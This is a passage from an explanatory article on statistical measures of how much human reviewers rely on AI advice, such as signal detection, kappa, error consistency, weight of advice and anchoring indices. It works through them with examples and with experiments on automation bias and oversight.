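As with the coin-tossing reviewer, copying a more accurate AI raises the reviewer's overall accuracy, here from 70 to 74 percent. But on cases the AI gets wrong, the reviewer's accuracy falls from 70 to 10 percent. The chance that the AI is right also stays at 80 percent when a copying reviewer agrees with it, but rises to 90 percent when an unassisted reviewer does, even though the unassisted reviewer is less accurate overall.

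Overall agreement is no better a guide. Selective reviewers agree with the AI much more than unassisted reviewers do, almost entirely because they accept more of its right answers. A group that accepted 80.6 percent of the AI's answers at random would match the selective reviewers' overall agreement, but its ratio would be 1 and its accuracy only 68 percent.

The ratio is also incomplete, because it measures only how strongly a reviewer's agreement indicates that the AI is right. By that measure, selective reviewers are little better than unassisted ones, but their disagreement is much stronger evidence that the AI is wrong. When a selective reviewer overrules the AI, the AI is wrong two times in three, whereas most of the answers that an unassisted reviewer would overrule are right.

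If a study reports only totals, a reader can sometimes recover the split. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. So if *q* is the AI's accuracy on the same questions:

Agrees when AI is right = (agreement + accuracy − (1 − q)) / 2q

Agrees when AI is wrong = (agreement − accuracy + (1 − q)) / 2(1 − q)

For the copying reviewers, the second formula gives (0.90 − 0.74 + 0.20) / 0.40, which is 0.90. This formula is very sensitive to small errors when the AI is very accurate. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported accuracy changes the result by ten points. The formulas also fail when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can then reject the AI's wrong answer and give a different wrong one.

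In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) split the results of ten data sets by whether the AI was right. The data sets held more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, and the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Their estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. The two effects are almost the same size, so the advice improved overall accuracy mainly because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

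The same data show that cases that mislead an AI also tend to mislead people who have never seen its answer, which makes real unassisted reviewers a less convenient comparison than the ones in the table. Berger and colleagues took cases on which one unassisted person had disagreed with the AI and looked at how a second unassisted person answered. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time. If assisted reviewers accept half of an AI's errors, they may be getting no more of those cases wrong than they would have alone.

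### Signal detection, kappa and error overlap

Researchers use several other measures to describe how people's answers relate to an AI's. Applied to the same three groups, they give these values:

| Measure | Unassisted | Copying | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.05 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −1.28 | −0.51 |
| Cohen's kappa, comparing answers | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

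Sensitivity and criterion come from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person reports one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. An overseer may miss errors because they can't recognise them, or because they need very strong evidence before they will report one. If H is the rate of agreement when the AI is right and F is the rate when it is wrong, then:

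d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A negative c means the person leans toward agreeing, which is sensible if the AI is usually right.

The two numbers help in judging attempts to reduce over-reliance. Suppose a warning makes the copying reviewers more sceptical, and they now agree with 60 percent of the AI's answers instead of 90. They accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject 40 percent of the right ones. The warning has changed c but left d′ at 0, and their accuracy falls to 56 percent.

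A positive d′ does not show that the AI helped, or even that the person looked at its answers. The unassisted reviewers have a d′ of 1.05 because they know something about the questions. An assisted group with a d′ of 0.8 would still be adding information, but less than it could have added alone. The formula also gives no finite value when a rate is 0 or 100 percent, because z is infinite there. If the AI is wrong in only ten cases, a careful reviewer may well catch all ten, and the analyst then has to adjust the rate by some convention.

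Berger and colleagues used a stricter version that counts only cases where the person's own judgment differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.4. Some data sets did not record what people thought before they saw the advice, so for those the researchers estimated the rates by comparing people who saw the advice with people who did not.

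A reader also has to check what a study treats as the signal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), the signal was the presence of a theme among the 16 words of a puzzle. Benk and Miller randomly assigned 290 people to judge whether the theme was present, either alone or with one of four kinds of help based on GPT-4's output, which was right 70 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with a c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone.

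The recommendations therefore changed which mistakes people made without changing accuracy much. But "signal" here meant that the theme was present, so c measured how readily people said yes, not how readily they agreed with the AI, which sometimes recommended no. Benk and Miller did not split their results by whether the AI was right, so we cannot tell from the shift in c whether people were copying the AI.

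*Cohen's kappa* deals with a different problem, which is that two judges will agree on some cases by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Its usual form calculates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each answer. If the AI and the reviewers all say yes half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, and the copying reviewers get the highest kappa of the three groups.

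This form does not take the truth into account. Two judges who are each right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 90.5 percent of yes-or-no questions, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. If half of the answers are yes, their kappa is 0.81, slightly higher than the copying reviewers' kappa, even though neither judge has influenced the other.

*Error consistency* fixes this by comparing mistakes instead of answers. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition software with people, applied the kappa formula to a record of whether each judge was right or wrong on each case. Chance now depends on the two accuracies:

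Agreement expected by chance = (human accuracy × AI accuracy) + (human error rate × AI error rate)

For the unassisted reviewers, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. They agree with the AI at that same rate, so their error consistency is 0. Error consistency also equals twice the covariance in Ghanem's formula, divided by one minus the chance agreement.

Error consistency can give good reviewers a bad score. The selective reviewers are the most accurate group and their verdicts carry the most information, but they score 0.31 because many of their remaining mistakes are AI errors they failed to catch. A high score also does not prove that reviewers copied the AI. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the mistakes of more capable language models overlapped more, even though the models had answered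 separately.

Goel and colleagues also point out that error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. Two judges who always give different wrong answers get a perfect score of 1. On questions with many possible answers, this ignores useful evidence, because a reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the AI is more likely to have copied it than one who gives a different wrong answer. Their measure counts only matching answers as agreement, and can also account for the probability each model gave to each option.

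### When only agreement is known

All of these measures except the usual form of kappa require the correct answers, which Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) did not have in *The LLM Effect*. They asked four experts in international policy to label the topics in interviews about AI policy in India, paragraph by paragraph, from an agreed list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview alone. For a second interview, the expert was to check labels already suggested by a version of GPT-4 and correct them where necessary. Each of the four interviews went to one expert with suggestions and a different expert without them, so a difference in difficulty between interviews could not explain the result.

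Agreement between the experts and the model averaged 43.9 percent without suggestions and 71.5 percent with them. These figures are kappas expressed as percentages, so the share of labels on which the experts and the model matched was higher. Agreement rose on every interview, by 48 and 42 points on two of them and by 12 and 9 on the others. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted.

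Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, which overstates the evidence against chance because their test treated about 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent, when they came from only four people and four interviews. A more cautious calculation counts each interview once. If the suggestions had made no difference, agreement would still have risen on all four interviews one time in 16.

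They concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts. The suggestions very probably influenced the experts, but anchoring means being influenced more than the suggestions' reliability justifies, and nobody knew how reliable these were. The model may have pointed out topics that the experts would have overlooked. In the worked example, kappa rises from 0.24 to 0.80 among reviewers who copy and from 0.24 to 0.61 among reviewers who check. Either copying or checking could produce a rise from 0.44 to 0.72.

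An earlier stage of the study suggests that the model may have narrowed the experts' thinking. Before the labelling, two experts drew up a list of topics on their own and two others did so with the model's suggestions. The pair without suggestions listed 27 topics and the pair with suggestions listed 12, most of them taken from the model. All four then agreed on a final 20, including five that the model had missed, such as policing and surveillance. With only two experts in each group, though, the difference may reflect the individuals rather than the suggestions.

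*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a bigger shift in a larger experiment, in which 410 paid participants labelled excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about COVID-19 in New York. Without help, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who based their decision about vaccination on data, rose from 4 to 19.

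Shared suggestions also made the annotators agree more with one another. All five people chose only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without help, but 38 percent when the screen highlighted the labels in advance. Researchers often take agreement between annotators as a sign that their labels are reliable, but it is much weaker evidence when everyone has seen the same suggestions.

### Counting missed errors and needless corrections

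Unlike Choi and colleagues, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) knew the correct answers, which experts had already established. In *Bias in the Loop*, they showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and people had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some of them wrong, modelling the errors on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

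Each person checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, whether anyone who rejected a value had to type in the right one, and whether the most accurate tenth of people would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, on which four values were wrong and three were correct, and they counted two kinds of mistake separately:

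Undercorrection = wrong values accepted / all wrong values

Overcorrection = correct values rejected / all correct values

Undercorrection is the rate at which people agree with the AI when it is wrong, and one minus overcorrection is the rate at which they agree with it when it is right. The study therefore measured both rates in Goldman's ratio.

Having to type in the right value made people less willing to reject the AI's. They accepted more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Accuracy was 68 percent with this requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference was not significant in a regression that controlled for people's characteristics. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss the increase in accepted errors, which matters in any job where a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

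Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three values made a meaningful difference, but people's attitudes to AI did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it, though they also rejected more correct values.

Beck and colleagues see this as a sign that sceptics review more reliably, but the mix of cases favoured them. Because four of the seven values were wrong, rejecting every value would have given 57 percent accuracy and accepting every value 43 percent. If sceptics rejected 10 percentage points more of both the wrong and the correct values, their accuracy would rise by 1.4 points in the experiment but fall by 8 points with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. Comparing d′ between the two groups would help to show whether sceptics were better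 at recognising errors or just more inclined to reject values.

People caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. At least some of the trouble with this last group was that people did not understand the tables, though copying the AI is also an obvious explanation for the misses. One table contained a correct value that people could confirm only if they knew a similar rule, and 79 percent of them rejected it. If they had simply been deferring to the AI, they would have accepted it.

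Every participant saw the AI's values, so the experiment cannot show why some people accepted wrong ones. Some may have trusted the AI, while others may have read the table, misunderstood the rule and arrived at the same number. A group that filled in the tables without suggestions would have shown how often people made that mistake on their own.

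## Recording a judgment before and after the AI's advice

To tell whether someone accepted a wrong AI answer out of trust or would have made the same mistake alone, researchers can ask for an answer before the AI's appears. Psychologists developed this procedure, called the *judge-advisor system*, to study how people take advice from one another:

1. The person (the judge) studies the case and records a first answer.
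2. The AI's answer (the advice) appears.
3. The person records a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

As in a crossover design, each person serves as their own comparison.

### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of influence is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

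Suppose a reviewer gives an AI-written report 40 points out of 100. A second AI gives it 70, and the reviewer then changes the score to 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if the reviewer adopts it completely. A negative weight means the reviewer moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the reviewer moved past it.

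If the first estimate equals the advice, the divisor is 0 and the weight is undefined. Researchers have to drop such cases, even though the AI's agreement may have made the reviewer more confident in a wrong score. If the two are close but not equal, the weight is defined but unstable. A reviewer who starts at 68, sees advice of 70 and ends at 73 gets a weight of 2.5. If the advice had been 98, the same five-point change would have given a weight of 0.17.

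Many studies count any weight below 0 as 0 and any weight above 1 as 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can hide the true size of the effect or create an effect where there is none. For example, a reviewer who ignores the AI but whose scores vary a little at random might have weights of −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The true average is 0, but after the adjustment it is 0.18.

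Even a well-behaved weight doesn't show whether a reviewer was right to change a score. The reviewer who went from 40 to 55 became more accurate if the report deserved 60, and less accurate if it deserved 35.

### Switching and keeping

On yes-or-no questions, a person either changes their answer or doesn't. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this situation, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the switching rate and the keeping rate:

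Switching rate = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and a correct AI answer

Keeping rate = correct first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer / all cases with a correct first answer and a wrong AI answer

Suppose a reviewer judges 200 answers alone, and then sees the AI's verdicts:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first verdict right | 120 | 20 |
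| Reviewer's first verdict wrong | 40 | 20 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 60 answers. The reviewer switches on 30 of the 40 answers where the AI is right, a switching rate of 75 percent. The reviewer keeps the first verdict on 8 of the 20 where the AI is wrong, a keeping rate of 40 percent.

Someone who cannot tell when the AI is right will switch equally often whether it is right or wrong, so their switching and keeping rates will add up to 100 percent. The imaginary reviewer's rates add up to 115 percent, which shows a slight ability to tell. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues combined, the switching rate was 34 percent and the keeping rate was 80 percent, for a total of 114. Those participants were about as discerning as the reviewer but much more reluctant to switch.

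Neither rate covers the 20 cases where the reviewer's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong. These are half of the AI's errors, and the AI's agreement gives the reviewer no reason to recheck them. The rates also make it hard to compare people of different skill, because an expert's wrong first answers tend to be on harder cases than a novice's.

If the reviewer never changes a verdict that the AI shares, the AI's advice raises the reviewer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent. But the reviewer's agreement becomes weaker evidence that the AI is right. At first the reviewer agreed with 75 percent of the AI's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, which makes Goldman's ratio 1.5. In the final verdicts these figures are 94 and 80 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Disagreement becomes slightly stronger evidence that the AI is wrong, since the AI is wrong in 44 percent of the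 final disagreements, compared with 33 percent of the first ones. An organisation that stores both verdicts can use the more accurate final one as its decision and the first one to check the AI.

### How much movement is too much

Deciding whether someone moved too far requires a standard for how far they should have moved. For numerical estimates, statistics provides one. Assume that neither the person nor the AI systematically aims too high or too low. Let s_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors, s_a the spread of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. If the final estimate gives weight *w* to the AI and the rest to the human, its average squared error is:

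(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

This is smallest when:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

Suppose the human's errors have a spread of 10 points and the AI's a spread of 5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8. If their correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 75/75, or 1. The best policy is then to adopt the AI's estimate, because the human's adds nothing. The best weight reaches 1 when the correlation equals the AI's spread divided by the human's, so with a more accurate AI, a lower correlation is enough for the human's estimate to add nothing.

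The spread of the final errors shows what the wrong weight costs:

| Weight on the AI | Spread of final errors, r = 0 | Spread of final errors, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human alone) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A person who moves halfway to the AI's answer does much better than they would alone but worse than the AI. This person moved too little, though someone could see the weight of 0.5 and conclude that the AI had swayed them too much.

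Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about 30 percent of the way toward advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research that attributes this underuse partly to egocentric bias, a tendency to favour one's own opinion. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a rule that moving 50 percent is rational if the advice is well meant and independent. By the formula, 0.5 is the best weight only when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and this holds whether or not their errors are correlated.

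Reviewers seldom know any of the three quantities, and they may overlook the correlation, as the radiologists did when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate evidence. In the example, a reviewer who overlooked a correlation of 0.5 would give the AI a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct weight of 1. A reviewer's average weight can also be right while the individual adjustments are poor, if the reviewer defers too much on cases where the AI is weak and too little on cases where it is strong.

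### The dispute over anchoring bias

Rastogi and colleagues argued in 2022 that people anchor on an AI's answer and stop exploring alternatives. Collins replied that the group's experiments on predicting students' results do not show a bias.

Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which it had that accuracy. For the main task of the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 percent. In the second experiment, they trained the AI without three facts that participants could see, such as how many hours a student studied, and its accuracy on the main task was about 60 percent. They took the assisted participants' lower accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong as evidence that anchoring bias does harm.

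Collins objects that participants could have avoided this harm only by ignoring the AI completely on those cases, and they had no good reason to. The experimenters had given them a figure of 85 percent, and the practice cases had confirmed it. In Collins's view, using credible information is not a bias just because the information turns out to be false.

Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a participant working alone is right 60 percent of the time, with errors independent of the AI's. The participant expects a student to fail and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is 85 percent accurate, the odds that it is right are:

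(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.15 × 0.60) ≈ 3.8 to 1

The AI's prediction has a 79 percent chance of being right, so the participant should switch. If the AI is really 60 percent accurate, the two predictions are equally likely to be right and switching gains nothing. Participants had been told that the AI was 85 percent accurate, so only someone more than 85 percent sure of their own prediction should have overruled it.

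The stated accuracy doesn't easily explain one of Rastogi and colleagues' results. In the first experiment, participants had between 10 and 25 seconds per case, and those with the most time rejected more of the reversed predictions. We would expect this if people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. Collins points out that the effect was barely significant and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The extra time may also have helped people who defer to the AI by default to find a clear reason to overrule it. Since nobody recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, we cannot tell from the data which explanation is correct.

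Collins seems right about the word "bias", because an experiment that misstates the AI's reliability to its participants is poorly suited to measuring whether they relied on it too much. The finding about outcomes still holds, but it was offset by the assisted participants' gains on the cases the AI got right. Whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was similar in every condition.

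Collins thinks people usually anchor too little on the AI's advice. As evidence, he reanalysed an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the unaltered model, and those who could change ten of the forecasts did worse. This fits the many experiments in which people with AI do worse than the AI alone, but it doesn't rule out that the same people trust the AI too much on particular cases.

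A better test would tell participants the AI's real accuracy, record their first estimates, and compare how far they move toward its advice with the shift that would make their estimates most accurate. The test could instead show them a number drawn at random, as Tversky and Kahneman pretended to do with their wheel. The dispute affects which remedy an employer should choose. If reviewers accept errors because they were told that the AI is 95 percent accurate when it is 80 percent accurate, they need the correct figure more than a warning about bias.

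### Whether distrust reduces the AI's influence

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people to test whether people follow AI advice only as far as they trust AI in general. If they do, an organisation could protect itself by hiring sceptics. Antipov (2026) describes the experiments in a Russian news article, *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?").

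Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. They then studied an investment, chose a provisional amount to invest, and received a recommendation from either a human or an AI, chosen at random. They could then change the amount, and they won or lost real money on the result. Human and AI advice influenced the final amounts to about the same degree. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

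Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how good a particular recommendation looks. Their earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), reports two similar experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.43. Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human. The few with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. Strong dislike of AI may therefore offer some protection against its influence that mild dislike does not.

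Experiments on financial advice have had mixed results on whether the source makes a difference. Stradi and Verdickt (2024, *Man vs. Machine*) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who responded less to an analyst's forecast when the analyst had used AI, because they found it less credible. But even a specific reason for suspicion may not reduce an AI's influence much. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*) found that a chatbot steered people's choice of fund just as strongly when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in the choice.

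Trust can also be high without visible influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. If some advisers argued for giving and others against, donations could have moved in both directions and left the averages equal. Recording each person's intended donation beforehand would reveal such changes.

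Reviewers' self-reported trust in AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do. Musso and Kappes did not examine whether the recommendations were good, so their results show how much people changed their judgments but not whether they changed them too much.

### Why a second judgment without advice is needed

People also change their answers when nobody advises them. They notice something new on a second look, or place the same impression at a different point on the scale. A before-and-after study counts these changes as effects of the AI unless it also measures how often people change their answers without advice.

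Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured such changes by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI, but each researcher also rated one human-written idea both times, without knowing that it would return. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were much less stable. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

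Changes of this size would make an individual weight of advice unreliable. Suppose a researcher rates an idea 5 and an AI rates it 7. By the study's estimate of measurement error, a typical change between two ratings is about 2.2 points. The researcher could easily change their rating by that much without seeing the AI's, which would give a weight of 1.1 or −1.1.

Averaging over many people removes only part of the problem. Someone whose first rating was unusually low will tend to give a higher one next time, closer to the average. The AI's rating will often be closer to the average too, so the person appears to move toward advice they have never seen. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that differences between ratings repeat perfectly. At that level, a second rating will on average be 41 percent closer to the group's mean than the first was. If the AI always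 gave the mean rating, the researchers would show a weight of advice of about 0.41 without any advice. (Some of the study's other analyses put reliability as high as 0.74, which would make it 0.26.)

That is close to the 0.43 in Musso and Kappes's experiments, but their participants revised each investment within the same round and could remember the first amount. Random changes should be much smaller over seconds than over weeks, so most of the 0.43 probably comes from the advice.

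Researchers can use a control to measure how much participants would change their answers without advice. On a random selection of cases, participants give a second answer without seeing the AI's, and the researcher computes their weight of advice from the AI's stored output. If the weight is 0.5 with advice and 0.2 without, the advice accounts for 0.3. Switching and keeping rates need the same correction, because people will fix some mistakes and change some correct answers to wrong ones just by taking a second look.

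Such a control helped Zhang and colleagues avoid mistaking a change in ratings for an improvement in their AI. Between the two occasions, they had tuned the AI to select ideas that matched the researchers' first ratings. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared when they allowed for the change in ratings of the unchanged idea.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used the before-and-after method with 28 pathology specialists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists estimated the same images again while seeing an AI's estimates. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The specialists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

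To avoid weights outside the range from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

It averaged 0.51. They also predicted the final estimate with a regression, which gave a weight of 0.55 to the specialist's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's estimate. They concluded that the AI had a moderate anchoring effect.

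The results do not show that the specialists moved too far, because the study did not calculate the best weight to give the AI's estimates. The specialists' weight of 0.44 is below the 0.50 that Rosbach and colleagues cite as rational. The specialists also gave the AI less weight when its estimates were poor, although they did not disregard those estimates entirely.

It is also unclear how much of the movement was due to the AI, because no specialist repeated the task without it. The variant measure makes this worse by counting a change in any direction as reliance. A specialist who goes from 40 to 30 percent when the AI suggests 70 scores 0.2, despite moving away from the advice. A specialist who ignores the AI scores 0.5 if their second estimate happens to be as far from their first as from the AI's.

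The regression does take direction into account, but it has a similar problem. If a specialist's two unaided estimates and the AI's estimate all scatter around the truth by similar amounts, the AI's estimate will help predict the specialist's second estimate even if the specialist never saw the AI's. The AI very probably did influence these specialists, but how much of the 0.44 is due to that influence is unknown.

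Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often specialists changed their verdict after seeing the AI's advice. Certain DNA tests require at least 25 percent tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the specialist switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times, even though the AI made the percentages more accurate on average.

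The researchers calculated an automation bias rate of 7 percent from the 38 harmful changes among 560 estimates. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a specialist can easily revise an estimate from 27 percent to 23 on a second look. But the 560 estimates also include many on which a harmful change was impossible because the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. The keeping rate excludes those. If, for example, the specialists had started out right and received wrong advice on 100 estimates, they would have given way on 38 percent of them.

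Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown, which raised the AI's weight in the regression from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this increase as stronger anchoring. But the countdown also made the specialists' unaided estimates less accurate, raising their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. By the best-weight formula, people whose own estimates get worse should rely more on the AI, so at least part of the increase may have been sensible.

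### How committing first changes reliance

Asking people for a first answer can change how they respond to the AI. They may want to defend the answer they recorded, or they may have examined the case more closely than they would have if they had seen the AI's answer first.

A randomized trial in 2026 measured the effect on 240 preservice teachers (students training to teach) at a Chinese university. One group judged classroom scenarios before seeing a generative AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. The first two groups received 12 recommendations, six that matched the experts' answers and six that were misleading. An answer counted as correct only if the participant chose the same teaching plan as the experts and the same reason for it.

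When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that committed first as in the group that saw the AI first. If 40 percent of the answers were right in the group that saw the AI first, about 56 percent would be right in the group that committed first. The odds of copying a misleading recommendation in full were 60 percent lower in the group that committed first.

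When the recommendation was good, participants who had committed first did a little worse (odds ratio 0.82, 95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). The difference could be chance, or committing first could really reduce accuracy when the advice is good. Committing first may make people better at recognising bad advice, or it may just make them less willing to change their answers, in which case its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. For example, suppose it raises accuracy from 40 to 56 percent on misleading recommendations and lowers it from 70 to 66 percent on good ones. Overall accuracy then rises by about 6 points if half of the recommendations are misleading, as in the trial, but falls by about 2 points if one in ten is.

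The trial also suggests that before-and-after studies underestimate how much people rely on an AI in ordinary work. Participants in these studies always commit to an answer first, while a reviewer at work often sees the AI's verdict before forming a view. To study such reviewers, researchers need a group that sees the AI's answer from the start, but they can't calculate a weight of advice for that group because its members give no first answer.

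## Randomly varying what the AI recommends

Researchers can measure an AI's influence even on reviewers who give no first answer, if they let chance decide what the AI recommends.

In ordinary use, a person and an AI may agree simply because both looked at the same case. For example, a gap in a proof can lead both the AI and the reviewer to reject it, without either influencing the other. If researchers instead choose the AI's verdict by coin flip, it is unrelated to the proof, its difficulty or the reviewer's existing opinion. Any link between the AI's verdicts and the reviewers' verdicts, beyond what chance would produce, must then result from the AI's influence on the reviewers.

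Suppose 100 reviewers judge the same answer. The AI tells a random half that the answer is correct and tells the others that it is incorrect. If 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second approve the answer, the AI's verdict moved the approval rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers can measure this effect without knowing whether the answer is correct. Both groups get the same amount of AI help, so the comparison isn't distorted if people work differently just because help is available. But it can't show whether people would do better without the AI unless the researchers add a group that works alone.

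### High and low anchors

When the answer is a number, researchers can show half of the participants a high value and the other half a low one. In 1995, the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a measure for such experiments, the *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if they repeat them. For Tversky and Kahneman's rigged wheel, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

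The index is closely related to the weight of advice. Imagine that everyone moves the same share *w* of the way from the estimate they would have made alone to the number on the screen:

final estimate = (1 − w) × unaided estimate + w × anchor

Random assignment makes unaided estimates about the same in both groups, so they cancel when we subtract one group's median from the other's, and the index equals *w*. The researchers can therefore measure the weight without asking anyone for a first estimate. Random changes of mind, which can look like movement toward the advice in a before-and-after study, also cancel. The divisor is not a problem either, because the researchers choose how far apart the anchors are.

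Medians protect the index from a few absurd answers, but they can mislead when people respond very differently from one another. If 60 percent of reviewers copy the AI's score and 40 percent ignore it, the median in each group is the AI's score and the index is 1. Averages would give 0.6, the true average weight.

The anchoring index measures how much the AI's number influences people, whether or not anchoring is the cause. Participants who think a number comes from a good AI have a reason to move toward it, so researchers have to compare the index with the weight participants should give an AI as accurate as they were led to expect. The anchors must also be believable. A reviewer may dismiss a score of 5 out of 100 for a decent report but accept a score of 45, so an index based on extreme anchors may understate how much ordinary advice moves people.

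### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a wrong AI output that the experimenters insert deliberately. In the most informative version, they randomly choose, for each person and case, whether the output is right or wrong. For a faulty proof, half of the reviewers see the AI correctly call it faulty, and the other half see the AI call it sound. Any difference between the two groups is due to the AI's output, not the difficulty of the case.

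In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark for a piece of student work in their own subject. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the recommended mark was always 5, which was too harsh for a student who had answered four of the five questions correctly (the fair mark was 8) and too generous for one who had answered only one correctly (the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly varied which of these cases a teacher saw and whether the label credited the mark to another teacher or to an AI, so the same errors appeared under both labels. The teachers could then change the mark. The researchers measured how far the revised mark was from the fair one, which they called the grading fairness gap.

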